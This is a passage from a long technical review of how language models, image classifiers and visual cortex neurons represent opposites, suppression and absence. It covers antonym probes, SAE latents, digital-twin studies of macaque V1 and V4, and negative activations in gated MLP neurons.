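In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) found antonymy very easy to detect in a model's activations. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They then averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly identified up to 98% of antonym examples, compared with 74% for synonyms. Cosine similarity between the words barely distinguished the two relations.

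Diera and Scherp also used a sparse autoencoder to change the activations. Adding the 256 latents that mattered most to the probe's antonym score made the probe switch to "antonym" on a further 79% of sentences about unrelated words. Removing those latents from antonym sentences changed the probe's answer in 62% of cases. They selected the latents using the probe's weights, and both numbers measure only the probe's answers, so they make no claim about what the model would write.

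Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, got almost the opposite result from the same Llama model. They took the two words of each pair from different sentences, kept every test word out of training, and used a probe that scores a pair by

$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v ,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two words' vectors and $W_r$ is a learned matrix for relation $r$. This kind of probe can handle an unordered relation. For example, $W_r = -dd^{\top}$ gives a positive score to any two words on opposite sides of zero along $d$. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, minus the score of a probe trained on random vectors. For antonyms the result was 0.15 in Llama and between 0.04 and 0.16 across the four models. The 0.16 came from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless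 of context.

The sample is small, however. Its 95,066 antonym examples came from only 137 pairs of word senses, all nouns. A pair could be used in a test only if both words fell in the quarter of the vocabulary held out for that test, which happens by chance about one time in sixteen. Each test set would therefore contain only about nine distinct antonym pairs.

The studies differ in several ways, including the layer and the parts of speech. The most important difference is probably that Diera and Scherp's model had both words in front of it. By the middle layers it could have compared them and represented the fact that they are opposites, which a probe could then read off. Cao and colleagues gave the model no chance to compare the words, so the relation had to be present already in the positions of two separately computed vectors. If this is right, antonymy is mostly something the model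 works out when it needs to. (Spelling may have helped as well. WordNet, the dictionary behind both datasets, lists pairs such as "able" and "unable", and Diera and Scherp's filters would not remove them.)

### Opposite labels in SAE dictionaries

In an informal experiment from 2025, SAE latents for opposite concepts were on average no more opposed than random pairs. Latents might be expected to show opposition more clearly than words do, since each is supposed to stand for one property. The experimenters used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20. They searched the automatically written labels for 20 pairs of opposite concepts, such as happiness and sadness, and compared the cosines between the matching latents with those of 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder directions.

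The search for the most opposed decoder directions found pairs with unrelated labels. At layer 10, the lowest cosine, −0.991, was between a latent labelled as the word "Great" in titles and one labelled as questions about converting measurements. Another pair, with a cosine of −0.92, was labelled "cooking and recipes" and "baseball games and players".

Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a slight tendency for opposites to have negative cosines, but they make it very unlikely that opposite concepts generally have antipodal latents, since cosines near −1 would have stood out. The antipodal pairs also have unrelated labels, but this is weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues found that such pairs are common among latents active on a large share of tokens, and a short label written from a few examples probably describes such a latent poorly.

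Two latents can be related even if their cosine is near zero. If "hot" is $(1, 1)$ and "cold" is $(1, -1)$, where the first coordinate is the shared topic and the second is the position on the temperature scale, the topic and position terms cancel in the dot product and the cosine is exactly 0. Two unrelated latents would also have a cosine near 0.

### Axes that researchers build and axes that networks use

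Subtracting "cold" from "hot" always gives an axis, and that axis may rank other words well even if the model has no single feature that runs from cold to hot. Suppose a model has one feature for heat, with direction $(1, 0)$, and a separate one for cold, with direction $(0, 1)$. "Soup" at $(0.6, 0)$ has a positive projection onto the difference, $(1, -1)$, and "ice" at $(0, 0.8)$ has a negative one, as they would if the model had a single temperature coordinate. High correlations with human ratings are therefore consistent with both designs.

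Moving a word along the axis doesn't settle it either, because adding $(1, -1)$ adds some heat and removes some cold, and either change alone could cause the effect. Making the two changes separately would help. Another test uses inputs that involve both poles, such as a tap that runs hot and cold. The tap, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, reads 0 on the built axis, the same as a word unrelated to temperature. If later layers treat those two inputs differently along these directions, the model is using more than the difference between heat and cold.

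*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the neurons involved in answering questions like "What is the opposite of big?" in several languages. Tens of neurons encoded either the concept in the question (such as "big", whatever the language) or the scale to which the word and its antonym belong, but no single feature encoded the antonym relation across all prompts. The neurons for the scale appeared only in the middle layers. A neuron that represents which scale is relevant could be equally active for "big" and "small", so it differs from a coordinate that is positive for one and negative for the other.

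The compass network that Prieto and colleagues trained is still the clearer example of a model using an axis, because its accuracy collapsed when they removed the coordinate directions. Kozlowski and colleagues moved words along their axes but did not test which abilities the model would lose without them.

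## What suppresses a visual neuron, in animals and in image classifiers

A researcher who subtracts "cold" from "hot" chooses both ends of the resulting axis in advance. With a single neuron, researchers can instead search a very large set of inputs for the ones that raise its activity most and the ones that lower it most, then see what each group has in common. Neuroscientists have done this for the visual cortex of monkeys and mice, and computer scientists have done something similar for networks that classify images.

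*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke, Karantzas and colleagues, 2026) reports many neurons that fire steadily at rest. One kind of image feature raises their firing above the resting rate, and a different kind lowers it below. These neurons don't fit the usual textbook description of a visual neuron as a feature detector, which fires when its preferred pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears in the part of the visual field that it covers, and is nearly silent otherwise. In that description, inhibition mostly keeps overall activity in check and is not specific to any feature.

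### Searching for the least activating images

Franke and colleagues used recordings of 453 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals, and 394 in V4, a later area that responds to shapes, textures and colours. Each set came from two macaques. The monkeys fixed their gaze on a spot while a screen showed 7,500 to 15,000 different natural images per session, each for 120 milliseconds.

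That is too few images to find the ones that suppress a neuron most, so the team trained "digital twins", networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. A twin takes its visual features from a network pretrained to classify images, and has a separate readout for each neuron. The team kept a neuron only if the twin's predictions for unseen images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average recorded responses. 443 neurons (98%) passed in V1, but only 205 (52%) in V4.

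The team then ran 1.2 million images through the twins, all scaled to the same overall contrast, and ranked them for each neuron from most to least activating. They also generated images by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to make the predicted response as high or as low as possible.

The least activating images are only informative for some neurons. If a neuron is quiet for almost every image and fires strongly for a few, its responses are highly skewed, and its least activating images are an arbitrary selection from many near-ties. Franke and colleagues called a neuron non-sparse if the skewness of its responses was below 2, and found 168 such neurons in V4 and 315 in V1. For each one, they used DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgements, to test whether the ten least activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images. This was true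 for all 168 neurons in V4 and for 281 in V1. So about 82% of the well-modelled neurons in V4 and 63% in V1 have a recognisable kind of image that suppresses them, or 43% and 62% of all recorded neurons.

A neuron's least activating images don't necessarily have anything in common. The team ran the same search on a simulated complex cell, a standard model of a V1 neuron that responds to an edge wherever it falls within a small region, and its least activating images shared no pattern. For a simulated simple cell, which is sensitive to exactly where light and dark fall, the least activating images had the same orientation as the preferred ones, but with the light and dark bars shifted. The least activating images of real V1 neurons differed from the preferred ones in more ways, including orientation, texture and how fine the pattern was.

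In mice, the team recorded 1,074 neurons in V1 and two neighbouring areas and found similar pairs of features, though they don't give a comparable share.

### The resting rate

A firing rate can't go below zero, so a neuron that is silent at rest can't signal anything by firing less. Franke and colleagues measured each neuron's resting rate while the screen was plain grey. Neurons with higher resting rates had less skewed responses. Their typical response to natural images was close to the resting rate, with responses to some images above it and to others below.

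If a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 50 times for one feature and 5 times for another, its responses relative to rest are +30 and −15. The resting rate is a less arbitrary zero than the one a sparse autoencoder learns, because it is the neuron's firing rate when there is no visual stimulus.

### Between the two features

To find out how a neuron responds to everything else, Franke and colleagues gave each of about 200,000 images two coordinates: its similarity to the neuron's most activating image and its similarity to the least activating one. They then fitted the twin's predicted response as a linear function of the two,

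$$r \approx r_0 + \alpha\, s_{\text{most}} + \beta\, s_{\text{least}} .$$

In non-sparse V4 neurons, the response rose smoothly with an image's similarity to the most activating image and fell with its similarity to the least activating one. The fit explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing either one alone also made the fit worse. In sparse neurons, the fit explained 13%, and only the most activating image mattered.

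This is good evidence that both features affect the response in a graded way, but 23% leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the responses are the twin's predictions. As with the axis from "cold" to "hot", the result doesn't show that the two features are ends of a single scale, since two unrelated features could produce the same gradient.

### Checks on real neurons

Franke and colleagues had recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4, each shown many times. For each neuron, they checked how the real neuron had responded to the test image with the lowest predicted response. In non-sparse neurons, the recorded response was usually near the bottom of the range and below the resting rate. In sparse neurons, it could be almost anywhere in the range, as expected if there is nothing to predict at the low end. Separately trained models also ranked the same images as extreme.

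In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings from monkey V4 and used them to choose the ten highest and ten lowest of 500,000 images for each neuron. They then showed the monkeys these images in a later session. The "preferred" images typically produced a stronger response than 98.5% of random images did, and the "anti-preferred" images produced a weaker response than about 94.5% of them. Neurons also fired less during the anti-preferred images than during the blank grey screen that followed. A rebound after suppression could account for some of that difference, but the images clearly do more than fail to excite the neuron.

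### What the reviewers questioned

The journal eLife published the study by Franke and colleagues together with its reviews. One reviewer called it a "tour de force". The other had several reservations:

- The twins failed for about half of the V4 neurons, which could cast doubt on the V4 results.
- Equal overall contrast doesn't guarantee equal effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron, so some suppression might come from contrast.
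- Earlier work, including a 2004 study by Tamura and colleagues, had already found feature-specific suppression, so "dual-feature selectivity" might not be much of a conceptual advance.
- DreamSim reflects human judgements, but the neurons belong to macaques.
- It was unclear what the newly found dimensions of inhibition are or how they arise.

Franke and colleagues responded by revising the text, without new analyses. They attributed the V4 failures to more complex neurons and missing context around the cropped images, and noted that they had analysed only neurons that the twins predicted well. They conceded that contrast effects "cannot be entirely excluded". They cited Tamura and argued that their new contribution is the broader principle that neurons in an area draw their exciting and suppressing features from a shared set, so an image that excites one neuron often suppresses another,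 even in a different monkey. They replied that they use DreamSim only to measure image similarity, and that human and macaque judgements largely agree. The reviewer accepted the revision.

The point about V4 still limits the 82% figure, since nobody knows whether the other half of the neurons behave the same way. The concern about contrast seems less serious. Gondur and colleagues found little average difference in contrast between preferred and anti-preferred images, and a blank screen, which has no contrast, suppressed neurons less than the anti-preferred images did.

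The second reviewer asked whether 2 was a good threshold for skewness. Franke and colleagues replied that they chose it for convenience, that neurons form a continuum, and that their main findings don't depend on the exact value.

### Describing both ends in words

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short description can capture what excites or suppresses a neuron. For each neuron, a language model read detailed captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating images and described the features of each set. An image generator then made new images from the descriptions, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them. Because image generators place things imprecisely, the team also tried many rotations, shifts and sizes of each image and kept the best. They did the same with random images for comparison.

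A description of an exciting feature passed if the best picture scored higher than 95% of natural images, and a description of a suppressing feature passed if the best picture scored in the lowest 5%.

| Area and feature | Pictures made from the description | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
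| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

In V4, verbal descriptions work as well for suppressing features as for exciting ones, but in V1 they work much less well for suppressing features. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, so that one description covers only some of them, or that words are too coarse for exact angles and spacings. The second explanation alone wouldn't account for the gap, since words are just as coarse for exciting features in V1, and those descriptions still succeed.

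All of these responses are predictions. The captioning model, the image generator and the twin were probably trained on similar photographs, so their outputs could agree for reasons unrelated to the neuron. The random images went through the same twin and did far worse, which suggests that such agreement is not the main explanation, but no one has yet repeated the test on animals.

### What the top images leave out

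Gondur and colleagues measured what a researcher loses by looking only at the images that excite a neuron. They used their V4 models in place of neurons and trained a new network to imitate each one from a limited number of examples. With fewer than about 5,000 images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than a random selection. Either type alone worked worse than a random selection.

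They also asked people to guess which of two images would produce the larger response in a model neuron. People who had first seen examples of both kinds did best, while those who had seen only preferred images did about as well as those who had seen none. But for units in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, preferred images alone helped as much as both kinds together.

The imitation experiment is weaker evidence for two-sided neurons than it looks, because adding the lowest-scoring images also helped when the target was a ResNet-50 unit after its ReLU, which has no negative side. Gondur and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical dog detector. A network trained to imitate it using only dog images may learn fine differences between breeds but not that cats and airplanes leave the unit off. Low-scoring images can therefore be useful even if they share no feature. The more informative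 result is that training on preferred images alone beat training on a random selection for the ResNet-50 units, but not for the V4 models.

Finally, Gondur and colleagues measured how much information the low end carries. They used the V4 models' responses to recognise objects, then clipped the responses to keep only the high end. It took about 2.5 times as many neurons with clipped responses to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet-50 units before their ReLU, it took 1.6 times as many.

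### Neurons that respond to an absence

A neuron in an image classifier can also respond to something that is missing from the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron $z$ encodes the absence of a concept $C$, in the context of an image $x$, if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

$$z(x \text{ with } C) < z(x \text{ without } C) .$$

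Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept. It also needs positive input, either from another concept or from its bias, because otherwise there would be no activation to lower.

Suppose a classifier has to tell Irish setters from spaniels. Let $A$ be 1 when the image shows a setter's coat and 0 otherwise, and define $B$ the same way for a spaniel's snout. The table gives two possible neurons.

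| Image shows | $\mathrm{ReLU}(3A - 2B)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 2B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 |
| coat only | 3 | 2 |
| snout only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron is most active when there is a coat and no snout. The second has a bias of 2 instead of the coat input, so it is active whenever there is no snout. Without the coat input or the bias, either neuron would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2B)$, which is always 0.

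Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The network learned to give its "no green pixel" output a positive weight from a unit that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responded to green. Because the network had no biases, the other pixels had to provide the positive input. A completely black image also has no green pixel, but the output for it would be 0.

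### Why the usual methods miss it

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the parts of an image to show which parts raised or lowered it. A simple version multiplies each input by its weight. For the first neuron above, an image of a setter's coat gives $3 \times 1 = 3$ for the coat and $-2 \times 0 = 0$ for the snout. The snout's contribution is zero because the image doesn't contain one, even though a snout would have made the neuron less active. Many attribution methods also discard the sign, so they would not distinguish suppression from excitation even if a snout were present.

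Looking at the most activating images has the same problem. They all show a coat and no snout, and they would look much the same if the neuron had no connection to the snout detector.

The remedy is to use images that contain the concept. Hesse and colleagues compute the attribution for one class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. On an image with both a coat and a snout, the snout now gets an attribution of −2. They also search for the images that minimise a neuron's value before its ReLU. Using the value before the ReLU matters because an image with neither feature and an image with only a snout both give the first neuron an output of 0, but their pre-activations are 0 and −2. Neither technique is a new algorithm, and the second closely resembles the neuroscientists' search for least activating images.

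An earlier method by Mu and Andreas can also link a neuron to the absence of a concept, because it labels neurons with logical formulas that can include NOT. But it derives these formulas by comparing where a neuron is active with where a concept appears, and doesn't test the effect of adding the concept to an image. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that this method had marked with NOT, activations fell no more than they did for random patches.

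### How common absences are in image classifiers

For each channel in the last layer of three classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 most activating images and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with one of the channel's least activating patches. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

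These counts are less striking than they seem. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the measured value is an average over positions in the image, so pasting in a patch that gives a channel very low values almost automatically lowers the average. The definition is also broad, because any neuron with an effective negative weight encodes the absence of something, even if no one could name it.

The effect on the classifier's answers is better evidence that absences matter. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog also activates the detectors for that breed. When they prevented any neuron from becoming more active than it was in the original image,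 the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the 84% therefore came from what the patches added, and suppression by itself had a small but real effect. (They used only one channel per image, so the full effect of suppression could be larger.)

Channels important for one dog breed often had patches from similar breeds at the bottom of their ranking. One channel important for border collies had low activations on patches of Leonbergers. This makes sense for a classifier that has to separate nearly identical classes, but the evidence is a few examples, for which the team hand-picked three matching patches out of eight. The full sets of eight were more mixed.

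### A shortcut based on absence

Encoded absences can undermine attempts to correct a biased classifier. In one public collection of skin images, harmless lesions often appear next to colourful stickers, and a network can learn to rely on the stickers instead of the lesions. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this association by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones. A standard correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" output. But the network chooses the class with the larger output, so the patch can still favour "benign" by lowering the "malignant" output. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalise the patch's contributions to both outputs.

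| Correction | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches on malignant images only | Malignant images with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| "Benign" output only | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Both outputs | 81% | 59% | 43% |

With both penalties, the network improves greatly on the standard correction but still misclassifies more than half of the malignant images that have a patch (last column). The patch therefore probably still counts as evidence of a benign lesion. Hesse and colleagues conclude instead that their correction removes the bias, because a network trained without any patches also reaches 81% on patch-free images.

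### Low values and high values

A suppressed neuron in V4 and a classifier neuron with an encoded absence can have the same wiring, with one feature adding to the activity and another subtracting from it. They differ in their resting level. Adding a bias of 4 to the first neuron in the setter example makes it compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 + 3A - 2B)$. Its values for "neither", "coat only", "snout only" and "both" change from 0, 3, 0 and 1 to 4, 7, 2 and 5.

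With the resting level at 4, a low value of 2 means that a snout is present, and later neurons can distinguish this from an image with neither feature. With the resting level at 0, those two images give the same output, and the snout makes a difference only when there is also a coat. The high value, 3, then partly signals that the snout is absent. Both neurons encode the absence of a snout under Hesse and colleagues' definition, so we can't tell from the definition alone whether a low value carries any information of its own.

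Classifiers like ResNet-50 pass most of their values through ReLUs, so their later layers often can't use the low end the way neurons downstream of V4 could. Gondur and colleagues found that responses in ResNet-50 became more one-sided in deeper layers, while those of real neurons in V1, V4 and a later area, IT, were all fairly two-sided. The features that lowered ResNet-50 units before the ReLU were also a poor match for those that suppress V4 neurons. (Functions such as tanh and leaky ReLU let negative values through, and Hesse and colleagues warn that a neuron could then signal presence with a negative value and absence with a positive one.)

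### Whether the two features are opposites

In V4, the exciting and suppressing features don't seem to have opposite meanings. If they did, two neurons with similar exciting features should also have similar suppressing ones. Gondur and colleagues tested this with 34 visual properties such as colour, contrast and curvature. Their method easily detected the relation in simulated V1 neurons, which were excited by one orientation and suppressed by the one at right angles to it. In the V4 models, the match was hardly better than after random shuffling. They conclude that a neuron's two features look like independent draws from the same set, though they caution that they had only 219 model neurons. Franke and colleagues also saw no consistent opposition, but they had not measured it. On the project's website, Franke and Karantzas describe the two features as often different in kind "rather than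 simple inverses".

This resembles the toy network that stored two unrelated features in one hidden number, where they partly cancelled when both were present. The setter neuron with a resting level of 4 has the same weakness, since its values for "both" and "neither" are close together, at 5 and 4.

The concepts that suppress a neuron in the classifier are more closely related to what excites it, but a Leonberger is an alternative to a border collie, not its opposite. The absence of a concept isn't its opposite either, in the way that cold is the opposite of hot, because "not hot" includes lukewarm water and things to which temperature hardly applies.

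Exciting and suppressing inputs do have opposite meanings in the simplest cases, where they differ along a single physical dimension. In a small network that Hesse and colleagues modelled on the motion detectors of fruit flies, that dimension is direction of motion, and one output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. In the simulated simple cell that Franke and colleagues used, it is the position of light and dark, and the cell responds most to one arrangement and least to a shifted one.

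## Negative values in the neurons of language models

In an image classifier like ResNet-50, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, whereas cortical neurons can signal by firing below their resting rate. Language models fall between the two. Most of them replace ReLU with $\mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, or with $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. Both functions dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, reaching their minimum near $u = -0.75$ for GELU and $u = -1.28$ for SiLU.

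Interpretability researchers have often ignored this dip and treated both functions as if they were ReLU. But neurons in most recent models multiply two numbers together, so they can also have large negative activations.

### Suppression by positive activations in GPT-2

GPT-2 (2019) has the older kind of neuron, which applies GELU to a single weighted sum of its inputs. Apart from GELU's small dip below zero, such a neuron can only add its output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream, not subtract it. It can still make a word less likely if $w_{\text{out}}$ points away from that word.

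Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular groups of tokens. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every token. "Prediction neurons" raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and "suppression neurons" lower them. "Partition neurons" raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary, such as tokens that begin with a space, and lower the rest. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers.

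A suppression neuron has a positive activation when it suppresses tokens, and the negative sign is in its weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the suppressed set, so their activation doesn't mean that the suppressed tokens are unlikely. The researchers suggest that a neuron that suppresses years becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain, and helps keep the model from being overconfident.

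Two neurons in the last two layers of GPT-2 medium have output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising the activation of one generally made the model's next-token predictions less certain, and raising the activation of the other made them more certain. The opposite directions have roughly opposite effects in this case, although both neurons act through positive activations.

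### Gated neurons can add or subtract

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models use gated neurons. Each has two input vectors, and its contribution to the residual stream is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation. (Gemma models use GELU in place of SiLU.) The activation is the product of the two numbers in front of $w_{\text{out}}$. The gate is "open" when $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is positive and "closed" otherwise.

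| Gate, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ | SiLU of gate | Linear input, $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | +5.28 | adds $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 | subtracts a little |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | +0.81 | adds a little |
| −6 | −0.015 | 3 | −0.04 | almost nothing |

When the gate is open, the linear input isn't clipped, so the neuron can subtract its output vector as strongly as it adds it. When the gate's SiLU value is slightly negative, it reverses the sign of the linear input and shrinks it. The result isn't always negligible, because the linear input has no limit. For example, a SiLU value of −0.28 and a linear input of 20 give −5.6.

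The sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, as it is for a signed latent. Reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution the same. We therefore can't interpret a negative activation without knowing which direction $w_{\text{out}}$ points.

The two signs also respond to different inputs. When the gate is well open, SiLU barely changes its argument. Writing $g$ for the gate value and $v$ for the linear input, the activation is then roughly

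$$g\,v = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+v)^2 - (g-v)^2\right].$$

A gated neuron has a large positive activation when its input has a large component along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}$, and a large negative one when its input has a large component along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}$. These two directions are perpendicular if the weight vectors have the same length. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts every gated neuron as two features, one per sign, with roughly perpendicular input directions and exactly opposite output directions. The architecture guarantees that the two features have opposite outputs, but not that they respond to opposite inputs.

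A comparison with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, supports counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a wide transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neurons that matched at least one transcoder feature typically matched two, one for positive activations and one for negative.

### The two signs in individual neurons

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined six neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B. For each neuron, they looked at the tokens closest to its weight vectors and at its strongest activations over 20 million tokens of text.

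One neuron in a language model both promotes and suppresses the word "when". Its output vector points away from "when", so a negative activation makes the word more likely. The activation is negative if the context has to do with time but the model isn't yet predicting "when". If the context has nothing to do with time, the activation is positive and makes "when" even less likely. Many of the neuron's largest negative activations are on the word "at" where the natural continuation is "at once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the training text includes machine-made paraphrases in which "when" replaced "once".

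In five of the six neurons, though, the strongest activation on one side of zero was more than twice as large as the strongest on the other. For example, a neuron that promotes "well" reached 18.63 on the "Oh" of "Oh, well" but never fell below −3.66. The stronger side was also often easier to interpret.

The most complicated neuron has an output vector that points towards the word "again", while both of its input vectors point away from that word. Gerstner and Schütze returned to this neuron in *GLUScope* (2026), which presents a tool that lists a neuron's strongest examples separately for each combination of signs.

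| Gate | Linear input | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | lowers | 67.7% | next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| + | + | raises | under 15% | no clear pattern |
| − | + | lowers | under 15% | no clear pattern |
| − | − | raises | 17.3% | "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once" |

The last row depends entirely on SiLU's dip below zero. Suppose the residual stream already leans towards "again", so that the gate and the linear input are both −1. The activation is −0.27 × −1 = +0.27, and the neuron makes "again" a little more likely. With ReLU, the activation would be zero. The boost also fades when the residual stream leans very strongly towards "again". If both values are −6, the activation is only 0.09.

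In the 2025 paper, the activation on "once" is negative because the neuron's linear input and output vectors both have the opposite signs from those in the other description. Both descriptions are correct, and in both the neuron promotes "again". A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would miss this case under either convention, because examples with an open gate have larger activations.

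These are good demonstrations that all four combinations can occur and that a closed gate can do something interpretable, but they aren't evidence that this is common. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, and they didn't test their interpretations by changing any activations. Even in the "again" neuron, two of the four combinations had no recognisable pattern.

### Closed gates that push back on everything

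Some of what comes through closed gates probably has no specific meaning. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) started from the observation that each layer of a language model partly removes what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the later layer is rejecting features that are wrong or irrelevant.

A closed gate offers a duller explanation. Suppose a neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both lie along a direction $d$ of length one, its gate value is −1, and the residual stream contains $s$ times $d$. The neuron then contributes

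$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-1)\; s\, d \approx -0.27\, s\, d .$$

The neuron removes some of whatever it reads, whether $s$ is positive or negative and whatever $d$ stands for. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a typical token. In most of those models' middle layers, more than half of the neurons had input and output vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction.

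To test the rejection theory, they replaced one layer's contribution with a random direction of the same length and measured how much of it the next layer removed. In the nine models where they found cancellation, the next layer removed only 1.11 to 1.26 times as much of the real contribution as of the random one. In seven models, it removed the parts that helped the prediction and the parts that hurt it at nearly the same rate. When they set the outputs of closed gates to zero in a single layer, the cosine between neighbouring contributions went from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. These results are strong evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation and that most of it isn't the rejection of particular content.

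Closed gates can also mislead someone who reads a neuron's function from its weights. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compared the sign suggested by the weights (whether a neuron reinforces or opposes what it reads) with the neuron's average effect on real inputs. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, the two agreed for 80% of neurons early in training but only 17% by the end, as more gates came to be closed by default. Leaving out contributions from closed gates brought agreement to 90–92% in every gated model tested.

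### Wasserstein neurons and grammar

The best evidence that models use this region for something specific comes from *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which focuses on a small group of neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution.

Researchers ran a language model on Wikipedia text and recorded each neuron's pre-activation on every token. For gated neurons, this is the gate value, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$. They rescaled each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1, then measured their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution, which is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the largest distances are called "Wasserstein neurons". They tend to give very different values to very similar inputs, and much of the unusual shape of their distributions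 is on the negative side.

The experiment changes the pre-activation $a$ of the top 1% of these neurons in each layer to

$$a' = \max(a, 0)$$

just before the SiLU. Positive values stay the same, and the outputs of closed gates become exactly zero. Two controls use the same clamp:

- One clamps a random 1% of neurons in each layer, averaged over ten draws.
- The other clamps the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, and as many of them as it takes to match the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text). This took 40% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

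The perplexity-matched control is more important, because a model that is worse at predicting text in general will probably be worse at grammar too.

Kong and colleagues tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an almost identical ungrammatical one. BLiMP covers 67 types of contrast. TSE covers agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table also gives the average over eight other benchmarks, which test science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

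| Model | Test | Unchanged | Wasserstein 1% | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
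| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

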